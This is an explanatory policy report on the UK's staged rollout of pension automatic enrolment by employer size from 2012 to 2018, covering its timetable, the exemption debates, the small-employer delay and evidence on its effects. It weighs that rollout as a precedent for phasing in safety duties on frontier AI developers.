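# Phasing in duties by size: the UK pensions rollout as a precedent for regulating AI developers

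## How a law can start in stages, and what is being compared

Staged commencement means bringing one legal duty into force on different dates for different groups. The groups are often firms sorted by size, where the largest must comply first and the smallest get a few more years. Between October 2012 and February 2018, the UK used this method to make every employer put its eligible staff into a pension. It began with companies that employed tens of thousands of people and ended with the smallest and newest employers, some of them households with a single nanny or carer.

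Lawmakers in several countries are deciding which safety duties to place on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and they too sort those companies by size. Whether the pensions rollout is a useful precedent depends on what a staged start is for and how it differs from other ways of reducing the burden on small firms.

### Four tools that are easy to confuse

Suppose a country passes a law that every commercial laundry must fit a filter to its drains, to keep plastic fibres out of its rivers. The law covers both a firm with 900 staff that washes hospital linen and a launderette with three.

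The law could use staged commencement, with different start dates for the two firms, so that the linen company has to fit its filter in 2030 and the launderette in 2034. From then on, both firms have the same duty regardless of size. Or the law could give a permanent exemption to laundries with fewer than ten staff. The launderette would then still need no filter in 2050, unless it had hired seven more people.

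The law could instead give the smaller firm lighter duties. Both firms would fit a filter on the same day, but the linen company would also have to pay a laboratory to test its waste water every month and publish the results, while the launderette would only have to keep the receipt. Or the law could apply the same standard to every laundry, whatever its size, and raise it over time, requiring filters that catch 30 per cent of fibres from 2030, 60 per cent from 2032 and 90 per cent from 2034.

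In 2030 the launderette's burden is fairly light under any of these. By 2040 it owes the full duty under a staged start or a rising standard, a reduced one under lighter duties, and none under an exemption.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Small and Micro Business Assessments* (2019), which is guidance for UK departments writing new rules, lists exemptions, longer transition periods and different requirements by firm size as separate choices. The default is to exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff, provided the rule would still deliver a "sufficiently large part" of its benefits. The guidance sets no figure for this and treats it as a policy judgement, but it includes two cases that illustrate how departments decide. In one, the government wanted energy suppliers to print a scannable code on household bills. The department exempted the ten smallest suppliers because they had about 0.2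 per cent of the market but would have paid 3.2 per cent of the cost. In the other, the government wanted to raise standards at badly run waste sites. About 40 per cent of the operators were small, so exempting them would have removed much of the policy's effect. The department kept them in, but with simpler management systems and cheaper qualifications.

Exemptions seem to be the usual choice elsewhere too. The European Commission's *Models to Reduce the Disproportionate Regulatory Burden on SMEs* (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises) draws on about 100 examples of relief for small firms, collected by an expert group. The group found exemptions in almost every area of regulation, but longer transition periods only rarely. It recommended partial or temporary exemptions where a full one would defeat a rule's purpose, and separately suggested that smaller businesses could have more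 time than large ones to adjust to new rules.

### What automatic enrolment is

Automatic enrolment requires UK employers to put eligible workers into a workplace pension, which the workers may then leave. Workers are eligible if they are at least 22, are below state pension age and earn more than £10,000 a year. Both the employer and the worker must pay in. According to a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, anyone who opts out within a month gets their own contributions back, and the employer must enrol them again three years later.

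The idea of automatic enrolment came from the Pensions Commission, which the government set up in 2002 under Adair Turner. *Making automatic enrolment work* (Johnson, Yeandle and Boulding, 2010), a review for the Department for Work and Pensions, retraces the Commission's reasoning. People were living longer, and millions were saving too little for the retirement they wanted. The Commission doubted that voluntary saving would ever grow enough to close the gap, and worried that compulsion would force some people to save more than they needed to. Automatic enrolment is a middle course that relies on inertia, because people who never get round to joining a pension scheme will mostly not get round to leaving one either. There was decent evidence for this. In private UK firms with at least 20 staff, average scheme membership was 60 per cent where the employer enrolled people automatically and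 41 per cent where they had to sign up. In American case studies, membership among new employees rose from between 20 and 40 per cent to around 90 per cent after a switch to automatic enrolment.

Parliament put the duty into the Pensions Act 2008. The Act left the start dates to regulations and allowed different dates for different kinds of employer, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Occupational and Personal Pension Schemes (Automatic Enrolment) Regulations* (2010). It also let the minimum contribution rise in steps, from 2 per cent of a band of earnings to 5 and then 8 per cent. So the UK used two of the four tools at once. The first was a staged start, in which an employer's size decided when its duties began. The second was contribution phasing, in which the contribution rate rose for all employers at the same time, whatever their size.

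The UK came fairly close to permanently exempting the smallest employers, but did not. Two-thirds of employers, around 800,000, had fewer than five staff, and very few of those had ever dealt with a pension scheme. Johnson and colleagues seriously considered exempting them but decided against it. An exemption would have excluded 1.2 million employees. The authorities almost certainly had no system for identifying which employers had five staff at a given moment. A firm could also have faced more than £1,500 in pension costs for hiring its fifth employee. Johnson and colleagues thought that if a firm shrank, two people doing comparable work there could end up with different pension rights depending on when each had joined.

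The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* finds that sorting firms into tiers can increase the net benefit of a regulation, but can also discourage small firms from growing past the threshold. The Regulatory Policy Committee warns that business can move to exempt firms.

A staged start causes a milder version of the same problem. Employment agencies told the 2010 review that those with early start dates would be at a disadvantage against those with later ones, because wages make up most of what an agency charges for. They asked for a common date. Johnson and colleagues refused because it would have been hard to identify all the agencies, and because 1.1 to 1.5 million agency workers would have entered the system at once. The agencies' complaint was reasonable, but the disadvantage ends when the last firm's start date arrives.

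### Why start with the largest

Governments that begin with the largest firms usually have five aims. The first is coverage, because a few big firms often account for most of the people a rule protects, or most of the risk that worries lawmakers. In the pensions rollout, large and medium-sized employers had about 15 million eligible workers, or 75 per cent of the total, according to *Automatic enrolment to workplace pensions* (2015), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. By the end of August 2015, only 58,000 employers had complied. Another 1.8 million were still to come, although perhaps a third of those had no eligible workers.

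Large firms can also bear the cost more easily. Much of the work of complying, such as reading the rules, changing the payroll software and filling in the form, is the same whatever the size of the firm. The expert group in the European Commission report put the average cost at one euro per employee in a big company, around four in a medium-sized one and up to ten in a small one. These figures are rough, and the group said it was collecting good practice and not aiming for scientific rigour, but it is hard to dispute that small firms face higher costs per employee. For automatic enrolment, the estimated cost of enrolling one worker and then processing that worker's decision to opt out was £7 for a large employer and £14 for a very small one. Most large employers also already offered pensions, as the Pensions Policy Institute's *PPI's Automatic Enrolment Day* (2020) points out, and so probably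 had some of the necessary payroll and personnel systems.

Supervision is another reason for staging, because a regulator can deal individually with a few hundred firms but not with a million. The Pensions Regulator, which enforces the duty, told Johnson and colleagues that it needed employers to arrive at an even rate. So did the National Employment Savings Trust (NEST), a government-created pension scheme that must accept any employer. NEST was planning for no more than 200,000 to 300,000 new people a month. When employers and pension firms complained in 2009 that the rollout was too long and too inflexible, the Department for Work and Pensions answered that operational constraints prevented it from going faster. The UK government's later consultation response, *Workplace pension reform*, again weighed relief for small businesses against the need for these bodies to take on employers gradually.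 So some of the delay for small employers was there to help the people running the system. Staging gives them more time before employers arrive, but it doesn't reduce the number they must eventually handle.

The fourth aim is to use that time to find mistakes. The Pensions Policy Institute lists a trial run with larger employers among the reasons for staging, and the National Audit Office concluded that the gradual rollout had reduced risks and left time to test assumptions. For example, the department had originally expected about 28 per cent of workers to opt out, but estimates of the actual rate by August 2015 ranged from 8 to 14 per cent. The same audit warned, however, that small employers were likely to respond differently from large ones. A trial on big companies is a good way to find faults in forms and computer systems, but it is a weaker guide to what a business with two staff and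 no personnel department will do.

The last aim is to give suppliers time to grow. Few firms comply with a complicated rule unaided; they buy a product or hire someone who knows the rules. In pensions, supply was a serious obstacle because providers could not make a profit from many small employers and low earners. Johnson and colleagues thought that without NEST the government could be confident of success only if it left out employers with fewer than 20 staff and workers earning under £14,000 a year. NEST filled this gap in the market, and the staged start gave it and the private providers some years to build up before hundreds of thousands of tiny employers needed a scheme.

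### Frontier AI models and the duties at issue

A foundation model is an AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing to produce and can serve many purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines frontier models as the most capable of these. Its examples from March 2025 came from just eight companies, five American and three Chinese.

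Developers train such a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros.

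Several laws and bills apply duties to companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute. This amount is a compute threshold, and a company that trains models above it is a frontier developer. Some of these laws and bills also set a revenue or spending threshold and require more of the frontier developers above it, which are the large frontier developers. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advise lawmakers to be ready to change the number or replace the measure as the technology changes.

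Four kinds of duty come up repeatedly. A developer may have to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it will find and limit the most severe risks from its models. It may also have to assess those risks for each new model, report serious incidents to the authorities, and let outside auditors check its work. Some of these duties depend on other people being ready, because audits need auditors who understand the models, and incident reports are of little use without an office that can read and act on them.

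The question is whether a timetable like the pensions one, with the largest developers first and the others on fixed later dates, would achieve the five aims for duties of this kind. This would be a change of approach, because size thresholds in AI law mostly exempt smaller developers or give them lighter duties, with no date set for the full duty to reach them. Competition may also matter more for AI, because a frontier developer may have rivals in a country that imposes no such duty, while a shop in Leeds competed mainly with other shops that owed the same pension duty or soon would.

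## The UK automatic enrolment timetable, 2012 to 2018

In January 2010, more than two years before any employer had to enrol anyone, ministers set a start date for every employer in *The Employers' Duties (Implementation) Regulations 2010*. This was called the employer's staging date, and for most employers it depended on the number of people in their PAYE (Pay As You Earn) scheme. PAYE is the system by which UK employers deduct income tax from wages, and a PAYE scheme is the tax authority's record of one payroll. Ministers changed many of the staging dates in 2012 but kept the method for setting them.

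### How an employer got its date

The Pensions Regulator measured the size of each PAYE scheme once, using the latest information it had as at 1 April 2012. The regulations make no provision for a second count, so a company that shrank from 300 staff to 40 in 2013 would presumably have kept the date for 300. When the duties first applied to an employer through one PAYE scheme, they covered all its other schemes from the same day, including any small enough to have a later date. A retailer therefore could not delay the duties for its warehouse staff by moving them onto a separate payroll.

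Ministers first announced the payroll count two years before it took place, so a firm just above a size boundary could in theory have reduced its payroll in time to fall into the band below. It had little reason to, because moving down one band usually delayed the duty by only a month or two, after which it applied in full.

PAYE scheme size was a convenient but sometimes poor proxy for employer size. Several employers can share a scheme, so a subsidiary with 12 staff on its parent's payroll could have had to start alongside the country's biggest companies. *The Employers' Duties (Implementation) (Amendment) Regulations 2012* let employers in this position choose a later date if they had fewer than 50 workers. One due to start in October 2012 could wait until August 2015.

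The final timetable, from the 2010 Regulations as amended, was as follows. Every staging date fell on the first of the month.

| People in the PAYE scheme on 1 April 2012 | Staging date |
|---|---|
| 120,000 or more | October 2012 |
| 50,000 to 119,999 | November 2012 |
| 30,000 to 49,999 | January 2013 |
| 20,000 to 29,999 | February 2013 |
| 10,000 to 19,999 | March 2013 |
| 3,000 to 9,999 | April to July 2013, in four bands |
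| 500 to 2,999 | August to November 2013, in four bands |
| 250 to 499 | January and February 2014, in two bands |
| 62 to 249 | April, May and July 2014, in three bands |
| 61, 60, 59 and 58 | August, October and November 2014 and January 2015, one date for each number |
| 50 to 57 | March and April 2015, in two bands |
| Fewer than 30: test group | June 2015 |
| 40 to 49 | August 2015 |
| 30 to 39 | October 2015 |
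| Fewer than 30: all others | July 2015 to April 2017, nearly all from January 2016, by PAYE reference |
| No PAYE scheme | April 2017 |
| New employer, first wages April 2012 to March 2013 | May 2017 |
| New employer, first wages April 2013 to March 2014 | July 2017 |
| New employer, first wages April 2014 to March 2015 | August 2017 |
| New employer, first wages April to December 2015 | October 2017 |
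| New employer, first wages January to September 2016 | November 2017 |
| New employer, first wages October 2016 to June 2017 | January 2018 |
| New employer, first wages July to September 2017 | February 2018 |

The number of employers in each band varied widely. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' impact assessment (2012) of the amending regulations, the first 15 dates covered only large employers, the around 6,000 with at least 250 workers. The next nine dates covered about 30,000 medium-sized employers. The remaining 1.3 million employers had fewer than 50 workers.

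Size was not much use for ordering the last group, because some 192,000 employers had exactly one employee and a strict ranking would have brought them all in together. Ministers instead used the last two characters of each employer's PAYE reference, which are unrelated to size. A bakery with 28 staff and a household with one nanny could start on the same day, and two identical cafés in the same street could start 22 months apart. The order was arbitrary, but it gave the Regulator and the pension schemes a fairly steady flow of employers.

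The test group was a set of small employers whose duties started before those of slightly larger ones. The Department for Work and Pensions said in 2010 that it wanted to learn what small employers needed, and adjust its approach, before the duties reached most of them. It later insisted on six months to evaluate the results, so the main wave did not begin until January 2016. The timetable therefore at least partly addressed the National Audit Office's warning that small employers might behave differently from large ones.

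Businesses that first paid wages after the count had to enrol their staff last, whatever their size. A start-up that hired its first worker in May 2013 and had 500 staff a year later did not have to enrol them until July 2017, more than three and a half years after an established firm with 500 staff. The grace period shrank from five years for a business that first paid wages in April 2012 to about four months for one that did so in September 2017. Employers that first paid wages from October 2017 onwards have no grace period. Their duties begin on the day their first worker starts, as The Pensions Regulator's *Getting ready* (2021) explains.

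### Starting early, and the three-month postponement

An employer could start before its staging date if a pension scheme agreed and the employer notified the Regulator in writing. It could then choose any earlier date in the table, or 1 December 2012. The largest employers had almost no earlier dates to choose from, so ministers let those with 50,000 or more people start in July, August or September 2012. Johnson and colleagues had recommended this in their 2010 review, estimating that it could bring in about 450,000 employees early.

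Employers could not generally choose to start later. Some had asked for this, giving the example of a retailer whose date fell in the run-up to Christmas. Johnson and colleagues rejected the idea because firms short of money would use it to put off the duty, and because too many employers would choose the same few months. The Regulator and NEST had told the review they could not manage that.

The review instead offered a waiting period, which became known as postponement. The employer's duties still began on its staging date, but it could delay enrolling a worker for up to three months. Brightmine's *Staging for pensions auto-enrolment begins* notes that workers could opt in during that time.

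Postponement was mainly meant to spare employers the work of enrolling people who were about to leave. Johnson and colleagues estimated that 190,000 of around two million enrolments a year would be for employees who left within three months. But postponement also meant that about 400,000 workers would be waiting to be enrolled on any given day, and the average saver could lose up to three years of contributions over a lifetime. Unlike the staged start, the option to postpone was permanent, and employers can still use it today.

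### How the contribution rate fitted in

The duty reached large employers before small ones, but the minimum total contribution rose for all of them at the same time. Under the regulations in their final form, the minimum was 2 per cent of a band of earnings until 5 April 2018, with at least 1 per cent from the employer. It was 5 per cent for the next year, with at least 2 per cent from the employer, and has been 8 per cent since 6 April 2019, with at least 3 per cent from the employer.

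Ministers timed the first rise in the contribution rate to follow the staging. Under the 2010 timetable, the last employers would have started in September 2016 and the rate would have risen that October. When ministers extended the staging to February 2018, they postponed the rise to October 2017, and later to April 2018. The Department for Work and Pensions said in 2012 that holding the rate steady avoided an unfair financial disadvantage for the vast majority of businesses.

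While some firms had the duty and their rivals did not, the difference in their compulsory contributions was never more than 1 per cent of part of the wage bill, which limited the competitive disadvantage of starting early. If the employer's share had risen to 3 per cent in 2014, the employment agencies that asked for a common start date would have had a much stronger case.

Somewhat oddly, the combination also gave the largest employers the longest time at the lowest rate. They had five and a half years, while the last new employers to reach a staging date had two months. Small employers started later, so they had less time to adjust before the rate rose.

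One sizeable exception applied to employers with defined-benefit schemes, which promise a pension based on pay and length of service. These employers could delay enrolling workers who already had the right to join such a scheme and had chosen not to. The delay could last until the end of September 2017, so a large employer with an October 2012 staging date might have left some staff out for almost five years.

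### Three employers

A hypothetical supermarket chain with 130,000 people on its payroll in April 2012 would have had a staging date of 1 October 2012, although it could have chosen to start in July, August or September. October is an awkward time for a retailer to start, but postponement would have allowed it to delay enrolments until around the end of December. It would then have contributed at least 1 per cent for its enrolled workers until April 2018.

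A furniture maker with 55 people fell in the band from 54 to 57 and had to start enrolling staff on 1 March 2015. The date would have been the same if it had grown to 90 people or shrunk to 35 by then. Under the original timetable it would have started on 1 July 2014, so the 2012 changes gave it eight more months. It then had about three years at the lowest contribution rate.

The third employer is a café with four staff that was already trading in April 2012, so its start date depended on its PAYE reference. If the reference ended in K5, the café had to start on 1 July 2016, 13 months later than first planned. If it ended in 92, the café was in the test group and had to start in June 2015. Suppose all four workers were eligible, stayed in the scheme and each had £13,000 of earnings within the band, the average for people at such small employers who had no workplace pension. The café would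 have paid £520 a year in contributions at first, £1,040 a year from April 2018 and £1,560 a year from April 2019. If the café had opened a few weeks later and first paid wages in May 2012, its start date would have been in May 2017.

### Why the smallest employers stayed in

The café might never have been given a start date. The coalition government that took office in 2010 asked Johnson and colleagues whether automatic enrolment covered the right people and employers, and they considered three possible exemptions. They estimated the effect of each:

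| Employers exempted | Workers left out | Contributions saved by employers each year | Administrative cost avoided per worker in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 0.3 million | £80 million | £140 |
| Up to four employees | 1.5 million | £380 million | £121 |
| Up to 19 employees | 3.4 million | £960 million | £86 |

(The review's summary gives 1.2 million workers for the middle option, the figure quoted earlier, while its detailed chapters give 1.5 million.)

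The first-year administrative cost averaged £43 per worker across employers of all sizes, so the smallest employers faced roughly three times the average. Only about one in twenty employers with fewer than five staff offered any pension. Many of those with a single employee were people employing a nanny or a carer, and consumer groups worried about the disabled people among them. An exemption would also have saved the Regulator over 45 per cent of the cost of policing employers, and the review considered the employers it would have exempted the most likely to break the rules.

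For some workers, the loss from an exemption would have been small. Johnson and colleagues considered a median earner who worked for an employer with fewer than five staff between the ages of 25 and 29 and then for larger employers until retirement. An exemption would have reduced that person's pension income from £225 to £221 a week. People who stayed with small employers would have lost much more. Of those who worked for one in 1997, 44 per cent did not change employer over a ten-year period.

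The review's strongest objections to an exemption were about its size threshold. One was that hiring a fifth worker would raise an employer's annual pension costs by more than £1,500, while an employer already under the duty would pay only £390 more for the same hire. Johnson and colleagues knew of no evidence that existing size-based rules, such as those on risk assessments or union recognition, had stopped firms from growing, but they thought that a direct cost of this kind might.

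Staging by size also meant that the Regulator did not have to keep tracking which employers had five workers. It needed only a single count on one day, and a small error would make an employer start a few months early or late. Under a permanent exemption, the same error would have determined whether workers got an employer contribution at all.

The review recommended that the duty cover even the smallest employers, provided that the government made it easier to carry out. Besides postponement, it recommended a higher earnings threshold, so that employers would not have to run tiny pensions for very low earners, and a simpler way to show that an existing scheme was good enough. The government put these changes into the Pensions Act 2011.

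### The delay for small employers

By the autumn of 2011, the economy was weak and the pensions industry suspected that ministers were having second thoughts about automatic enrolment. The National Association of Pension Funds (NAPF) wrote to the Chancellor, George Osborne, because it feared he might exempt small businesses or postpone the start (*Delaying pension reforms will leave millions on track for a poor old age*, 2011). Lappin (2012) reports in *Small but fatal?* that the pensions minister, Steve Webb, had been saying there would be no delay.

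On 28 November 2011, Webb announced a delay. Employers with fewer than 50 workers would not have to start automatic enrolment until after the next general election. The largest employers would still begin in October 2012, and no employer would be exempt. Webb said that small businesses were "operating in tough economic times" and needed breathing space (Gompertz, 2011, *Pension reforms delayed*).

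The economy may well have justified a delay, but it doesn't explain the length of this one. In its impact assessment, the department said the aim was to ensure that no employer with fewer than 50 workers became subject to the duty "during this Parliament". The election was likely to be in May 2015, and the test group's new date was 1 June 2015. Ministers probably did not want a million small businesses to start paying for a new duty shortly before the election.

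Unions and pension funds criticised the delay. Brendan Barber of the Trades Union Congress called it "a grave disappointment". Joanne Segars, the NAPF's chief executive, was relieved that every employer would still be covered eventually, but argued in *Government changes auto-enrolment timetable* (2011) that it was time "to press play, not pause". Webb replied that the change was "fairly incremental" and that around five million people would be in a pension by the election anyway.

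The announcement also caused some confusion. Pensions Expert's *Webb creates auto-enrolment uncertainty* reported that the department's figures at first showed the delay covering medium-sized firms too, and that the department had to take the figures off its website. Ministers had guaranteed the dates of employers with 3,000 or more people, but those with 50 to 3,000 had to wait for new ones. In January 2012, the government confirmed in *New timetable clarifies automatic enrolment starting dates* that the dates would not change for employers with 250 or more staff. When it consulted on the draft regulations that spring, most of the 23 respondents wanted certainty above all, and only a few welcomed the delay.

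Taking the small employers out left a gap in the timetable between the spring of 2014 and the summer of 2015. The department spread the medium-sized employers across it so that the rollout would not stop and lose momentum. This seems to be why firms with 58, 59, 60 and 61 people each had a separate starting month. Some medium-sized firms started a month earlier than first planned and others up to nine months later. Most employers with fewer than 30 people started between 13 and 18 months later. A few with 30 to 49 started earlier, because they now had their own dates instead of waiting for their PAYE reference to come up.

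The department estimated that the delay would make 4.75 million eligible people at small employers wait about a year longer, or 3.4 million after allowing for those who would opt out. By the department's figures, small employers had only 26 per cent of all eligible workers, but the 4.75 million were 43 per cent of the eleven million who did not yet have a workplace pension with an employer contribution of at least 3 per cent. The people with the most to gain therefore worked disproportionately for the employers whose duties started last, which qualifies the argument that starting with the largest firms reaches most of the people a rule is meant to help.

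The department expected the changes to reduce pension saving by £10.2 billion up to 2019/20, about a quarter of the extra saving it had previously expected. Employers' costs would fall by £3.8 billion, but only £2.0 billion of that would go to employers with fewer than 50 workers. Large employers would save £1.2 billion because ministers had also postponed the rise in the contribution rate for employers of all sizes. The department estimated that this postponement would reduce people's lifetime welfare by £2 billion to £3 billion, while the later staging dates would have a negligible effect.

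### Letters, declarations and payroll

Each employer had to know its own staging date for the timetable to work, so the Regulator planned to write to employers in advance, telling them their date and what they had to do. Large employers would get letters 18, 12 and 3 months before their staging date, and smaller employers 12 and 3 months before.

After enrolling its staff, an employer had to make a declaration of compliance to the Regulator, stating which pension scheme it used, how many workers it had enrolled, how many were already saving and how many were not eligible. The Regulator could check these figures against tax records and information from pension schemes. Employers have to repeat the declaration at each re-enrolment, every three years. The Regulator had told Johnson and colleagues that without this it expected an "inevitable erosion of compliance". If an employer did nothing,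 the Regulator could send warning letters, issue formal notices, impose fines and finally prosecute.

Even with the staging, the workload was concentrated towards the end. In written evidence to Parliament, the Department for Work and Pensions estimated that about 1.8 million small and micro employers might have to go through the process by 2018, and that the number starting it would peak between July and September 2017. Existing employers had all reached their staging dates by then. The peak came because new employers had been left until last, so two full years' worth of them reached their dates in July and August.

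Employers also needed a pension scheme that would accept them. NEST had to accept any employer, charged a fixed rate, and used a government loan to start up. According to Corporate Adviser's *Auto enrolment timeline*, it opened in July 2011, 15 months before the first staging date and almost four years before the test group's. To keep NEST focused on low and moderate earners, the government capped how much a member could pay in each year and barred most transfers in and out. In 2012, the department expected about 750,000 employers to use NEST for at least some of their staff, and about four million workers to join.

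Many small employers were nervous about choosing a pension scheme and being blamed if it performed badly. Johnson and colleagues did not want to put them into NEST by default, but their review recommended that the Regulator's letters state as strongly as possible that NEST was designed for them.

The remaining work was in payroll. An employer has to check each worker's age and earnings, calculate the contribution, deduct the worker's share, pay the money over and refund anyone who opts out in time. The calculation was difficult for companies with an existing pension, because most of them based contributions on basic pay, starting from the first pound, while the legal minimum applied to a band of total earnings, including overtime and bonuses. Changing the software could be costly, and the review warned that some employers might take the opportunity to cut a generous scheme to the minimum.

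It therefore proposed letting them keep their own definition of pay if they passed one of three tests. A scheme would qualify if total contributions came to at least 9 per cent of pensionable pay, including 4 per cent from the employer. The minimum total would be 8 per cent if pensionable pay made up at least 85 per cent of the wage bill, and 7 per cent if all pay was pensionable. In both of those cases, the employer would have to contribute at least 3 per cent.

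A small employer usually had no existing scheme to adapt, so it had to set everything up from scratch. The Regulator's guidance for new employers illustrates the work involved. They need to choose a scheme, find out how long it takes to admit a member, collect each worker's date of birth, salary, National Insurance number and contact details, and prepare any payroll software they use. Employers have six weeks from the day a worker qualifies to complete the enrolment.

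## What happened as automatic enrolment reached smaller employers

By the end of August 2015, 58,000 employers, including almost all the large and medium-sized ones, had enrolled 5.4 million workers, according to the National Audit Office. By the end of 2019, 1.6 million employers had enrolled 10.2 million, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Automatic Enrolment evaluation report 2019* (2020). The first 4 per cent of employers therefore accounted for more than half of the workers enrolled, with about 93 each, compared with about three each for the rest.

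These figures don't show how many of those workers would have joined a pension anyway, or how many stayed in. To find out, researchers need to compare employers that had the duty with similar ones that did not. The staged start made this possible because, for more than five years, some employers had the duty while others did not yet have it.

### How the start dates became an experiment

The best evidence comes from *What Can We Learn about Automatic Enrollment into Pensions from Small Employers?* (Cribb and Emmerson, 2021), by two economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute in London. The paper gives estimates for both ends of the rollout, using a large official survey of pay in which employers report each April whether a sample of their staff belong to a workplace pension.

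For medium and large employers, the economists compared size bands that had reached their staging dates with bands that had not. Bigger employers had more people in pensions to begin with, so they compared changes in participation over time rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose participation rose from 50 to 88 per cent in a band that had started, and from 40 to 43 per cent in a band that had not. The first band gained 38 percentage points, but about three of those would probably have happened without automatic enrolment, so the estimated effect is 35 points.

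The method assumes that participation in the two bands would have changed by the same amount without the duty. This seems reasonable because the bands had moved roughly in parallel before 2012, and the economists found an effect of only 0.2 points when they repeated the calculation as if the rollout had begun three years earlier.

Automatic enrolment raised participation among eligible private-sector staff at these employers by about 37 percentage points, to 88 per cent. It raised average contributions from 7 per cent of earnings to about 8 per cent, counting people without a pension as contributing nothing. Most of the new savers were on very low contributions, but the share of staff whose employer paid in more than 2 per cent of earnings rose by eight percentage points, when the law required only 1 per cent of a band of earnings.

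The effect also varied with employer size. It was 30 percentage points at employers with at least 30,000 staff and 41 points at those with 58 to 159, mainly because fewer people at the smaller firms had a pension beforehand.

Cribb and Emmerson had a cleaner test for the smallest employers. The staging dates of employers with fewer than 30 people depended on the last two characters of their PAYE reference. The tax authority issues these references in sequence, giving the same two characters to 20 new employers before moving on to the next pair. It changes pairs almost 60 times a day, so the characters are close to random, and groups of employers sorted by them should be alike in everything except their staging date.

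The economists compared two groups of workers in April 2016. The first was eligible staff at employers that had between 2 and 29 employees in 2012 and a staging date between June and November 2015. Most of these employers were in the test group. The comparison group worked for employers of the same size with staging dates in May 2016 or later. The economists left out employers with dates in between because some could still have been using the three-month postponement.

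Among staff whose employers had started automatic enrolment, 70.1 per cent were in a workplace pension, compared with 23.2 per cent of staff whose employers had not. After adjusting for small differences between the two groups, Cribb and Emmerson estimated the effect at 44 percentage points. The estimate is not very precise, because their sample had only 291 people in the first group and almost 14,000 in the second. The true effect could plausibly be from about 39 to 49 points.

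Two further checks support it. The economists sorted employers with more than 100 staff by the same characters, which did not affect their start dates, and found a difference of 0.2 points. By April 2018, when every established small employer had reached its start date, participation at small employers was 72 per cent.

Contributions nearly doubled, rising by an average of £45 a month per eligible employee from a low base of about £50. Much of the change came from people who began saving at rates below 2 per cent of their pay, but the share saving at least 10 per cent also roughly doubled, from 6.6 to nearly 13 per cent.

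So the duty had at least as large an effect on workers at the smallest employers as on those at the largest, but it left them with lower participation. Cribb and Emmerson show how participation varied in April 2016 among eligible private-sector staff whose employers had already started:

| Employees in 2016 | Eligible staff in a workplace pension |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 88% |
| 5,000 to 9,999 | 91% |
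| 1,000 to 4,999 | 87% |
| 500 to 999 | 88% |
| 250 to 499 | 87% |
| 100 to 249 | 84% |
| 50 to 99 | 77% |
| 25 to 49 | 67% |
| 2 to 24 | 63% |

Participation hardly changes between employers with 250 staff and those with 10,000, but it falls steeply among employers with fewer than 100. Results from the first year of the rollout were therefore a poor guide to the last two years.

### Why fewer people save at small employers

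Differences between the people that small and large firms employ explain almost none of the gap in participation. Staff at small firms do earn less on average and change jobs more often, and both make a pension less attractive. Participation was 25.7 points lower at employers with fewer than 25 staff than at those with 10,000 or more, and it was still 24.8 points lower when Cribb and Emmerson compared workers of the same sex, age, pay, hours, length of service, industry and occupation.

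Small employers also pay in less. Among people in a pension, the average employer contribution was 3.5 per cent of earnings at employers with fewer than 50 staff and 5.8 per cent at those with 500 or more. To test whether contributions affect participation, the economists compared 135 very large employers that contributed different amounts. Participation was about one percentage point higher where the employer paid in an extra 1 per cent of earnings, and most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for who worked there. If workers at small firms respond similarly, lower contributions would explain at most two or three points of the gap in participation.

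That leaves differences the survey did not measure. Workers at small firms may be less inclined to save, for reasons unrelated to their age or pay. They may also follow the example of an owner who would rather put money into the business than into a pension. Some small employers may explain the scheme badly, or illegally offer slightly higher pay to anyone who opts out. Others may never enrol their staff. Cribb and Emmerson had no direct evidence on how much any of these matters.

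For the Department for Work and Pensions' *Automatic Enrolment* (2018), the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 2,698 employers with 1 to 29 workers, all of which had enrolled staff between September 2016 and March 2017. The employers reported that 14 per cent of the staff they enrolled had opted out within a month, another 2 per cent had left later and the rest had stayed in. The reported opt-out rate was 13 per cent at employers with 5 to 29 workers and 23 per cent at those with fewer than five.

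Ipsos MORI found that about 85 per cent of workers stayed in a pension once enrolled, but the IFS economists found that only about 70 per cent of eligible workers at small employers were in one. The two figures cover different employers at different times, so they need not match exactly. But part of the difference may well be workers whose employers had not enrolled them, because Ipsos MORI spoke only to employers that had enrolled people, while the IFS economists counted all eligible workers.

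The law requires employers to tell their workers about automatic enrolment in writing, but even among the employers in the survey, 18 per cent said they had sent no letter or email. The figure was 10 per cent for employers with 5 to 29 workers and 30 per cent for those with fewer than five. Many of the smallest employers told workers face to face instead, which is understandable in a business with two staff but does not meet the legal requirement.

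At employers with fewer than five workers, people were somewhat more likely to opt out if they worked part-time, were in their fifties, had been in the job for at least ten years or earned £40,000 or more. In that earnings group, 32 per cent opted out. Opt-outs were slightly less common where the employer approved of pensions. None of these factors explained much, and Ipsos MORI thought workers' own attitudes and circumstances probably mattered more.

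### What the duty cost small employers

Setting up automatic enrolment was fairly cheap for most of these employers. In the same survey for the Department for Work and Pensions, the median cost was £400, not counting pension contributions. About a quarter of the employers that could give a figure said it had cost them nothing.

| | 1 to 4 workers | 5 to 29 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Median set-up cost | £200 | £500 |
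| Mean set-up cost | £530 | £1,016 |
| Reported no cost | 35% | 20% |

The means are about twice the medians because a minority paid far more than the typical employer. The smallest employers also spent more per worker. An employer with two staff that paid the median of £200 spent £100 per worker, while one with 20 staff that paid £500 spent £25. The £100 figure is close to the £121 per worker that Johnson and colleagues estimated in 2010 as the first-year administrative cost for employers with fewer than five staff.

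Just over half of the employers said that complying had been easy, and 28 per cent said it had been difficult. Of those that relied on unpaid help with their payroll or bookkeeping, 42 per cent found it difficult. Employers that took advice from an accountant or finance firm when choosing a scheme found complying easier. After the initial set-up, 70 per cent found the work easy to keep up with, and most of those that spent extra staff time on it needed less than half a day a month.

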